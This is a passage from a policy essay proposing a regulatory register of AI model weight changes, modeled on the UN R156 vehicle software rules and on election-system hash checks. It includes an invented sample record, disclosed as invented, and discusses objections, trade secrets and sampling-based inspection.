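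The provider would keep a "trustworthiness profile" of the system and track it over time. Some changes would be serious enough to require escalation, while others would be permissible but large enough that users should be told. Ferrario and Hatherley focus on changes over time, so they don't address two copies that behave differently on the same day, such as A-1 and its 8-bit version.

Their proposal would work well alongside a register. The developer would record every change of weights for the regulator, but tell customers only about those that could affect their work. Someone would still have to set the thresholds for telling customers, and if developers set them alone, they could be as lenient with themselves as they now are in deciding what counts as "substantially modified" in California. A regulator with the full register could at least compare the announcements with the recorded changes.

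### A sample record for Model A

The table below combines these ideas in one record, shown as it would read after the August update. All the dates, numbers and hashes are invented.

| Field | Release | June update | August update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing number | A1-01 | A1-01 | A1-02 |
| Parent checkpoint | None | 7c1e… | 29fd… |
| Cumulative compute | 8×10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP | 1.05×10²⁶ FLOP |
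| Data summary | Version 1 | Version 1; June data not yet covered | Version 1; June and August data not yet covered |
| Manifest hash, for the regulator | 7c1e… | 29fd… | e853… |
| Public commitment | 3ab2… | 90d7… | c41f… |
| Derived files | b04a…, an 8-bit copy | None | None |
| Serving configuration | 5e08…; 1f93… for the 8-bit copy | 5e08… | d672… |
| Release name and dates | A-1, 2 March to 9 June; 8-bit copy as A-1 from 20 March | A-1, 9 June to 11 August | A-1, from 11 August |
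| Evaluated checkpoint | 7c1e… | 7c1e…, results reused | 7c1e…, results reused |

In June the developer would add an entry giving 9 June as the last day the release weights were in use, and leave the original entry unchanged. The serving configuration is recorded as a hash of a separate file containing the system prompt, safety classifiers and other settings. That file would have its own dated log.

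The data summary row shows a gap that the current forms could hide. Because the public summary doesn't have to be updated until September, A-1 could run for three months on weights whose training data the summary didn't fully describe. When the developer published version 2 of the summary, it would append an entry stating that this version covered 29fd… and e853….

The last row would probably prompt the most questions. The developer tested the release weights and then relied on those results through two rounds of training. That may be reasonable for a small update, but the August weights were trained with 31% more compute than the ones it tested. They also need a transparency report in California. A regulator could reasonably ask for new tests before accepting that report.

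Suppose the cyberattack involving A-1 took place on 14 September. The product name and date would narrow the search to the August weights and the 8-bit copy of the release weights. Identifying which one the attacker used would require the developer's server logs. This is still much better than searching every checkpoint the developer ever made.

An inspector would still need the training records to check the compute figure and the parent, but could use the hashes to work out which records to request.

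### Objections and replies

Carmakers have already raised the paperwork objection. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) notes that OICA, their international association, doubted the value of adding RXSWIN provisions to each UN regulation and thought this might create circular references. A separate GlobalAutoRegs document, also titled *UN R156*, describes a proposal to drop the requirement to redeclare software versions after every change, since manufacturers would already declare them under each regulation.

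For AI, software could write most of the record. If a developer changed the weights behind ten product names every week, the register would gain 520 entries a year. A database could easily store that many, but it would be far too many for officials to review. People would need to review only the updates that might change the filing number and a sample of the rest. Smaller developers have less automation, so it would make sense to start with the most capable models.

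Companies may also worry about trade secrets. Salted commitments hide the weights and their hashes, and Regulation 156 already requires authorities to treat manufacturers' proprietary information as confidential. The dates are harder to hide, and in a public register they would show competitors how often a developer retrains each model. Sudden activity might also reveal a coming launch. Publishing the entries after a few months would reduce this problem, as long as the regulator received them at once.

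Voting systems support the objection about delayed safety fixes. In 2019 the Associated Press found that most US election jurisdictions were using Windows 7 or older, months before Microsoft was due to end free support. Manufacturers couldn't install a newer version without getting the changed system certified. An AI developer that had to wait for approval before replacing a dangerous model would leave users exposed in the meantime.

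However, a developer can record a change without asking permission for it. Regulators could keep advance review for large planned changes and let developers make urgent fixes first and explain them afterwards.

Making sure that someone checks the hashes would be harder. Zero Day reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the EAC in 2008 to develop a way to test manufacturers' hash-checking tools. Four years later, the GAO found that the EAC had no plans to do so. Mechler discovered the ES&S fault by accident in 2020. Most election offices also didn't check hashes before and after each election.

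California could repeat this mistake. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, but that power won't achieve much unless an agency has the staff and equipment to use it. If developers filed thousands of hashes and nobody compared them with a running model, the register would mainly help after an incident, by making it harder for a developer to change its story.

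Regular checks needn't be expensive, because the inspector can test a random sample of servers, as with segments of a training run. If 5% of all the servers held unregistered weights, a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one of them. The inspector should choose the servers, use software that the developer didn't write, and include a few deliberately wrong or missing hashes to confirm that the check detects them.
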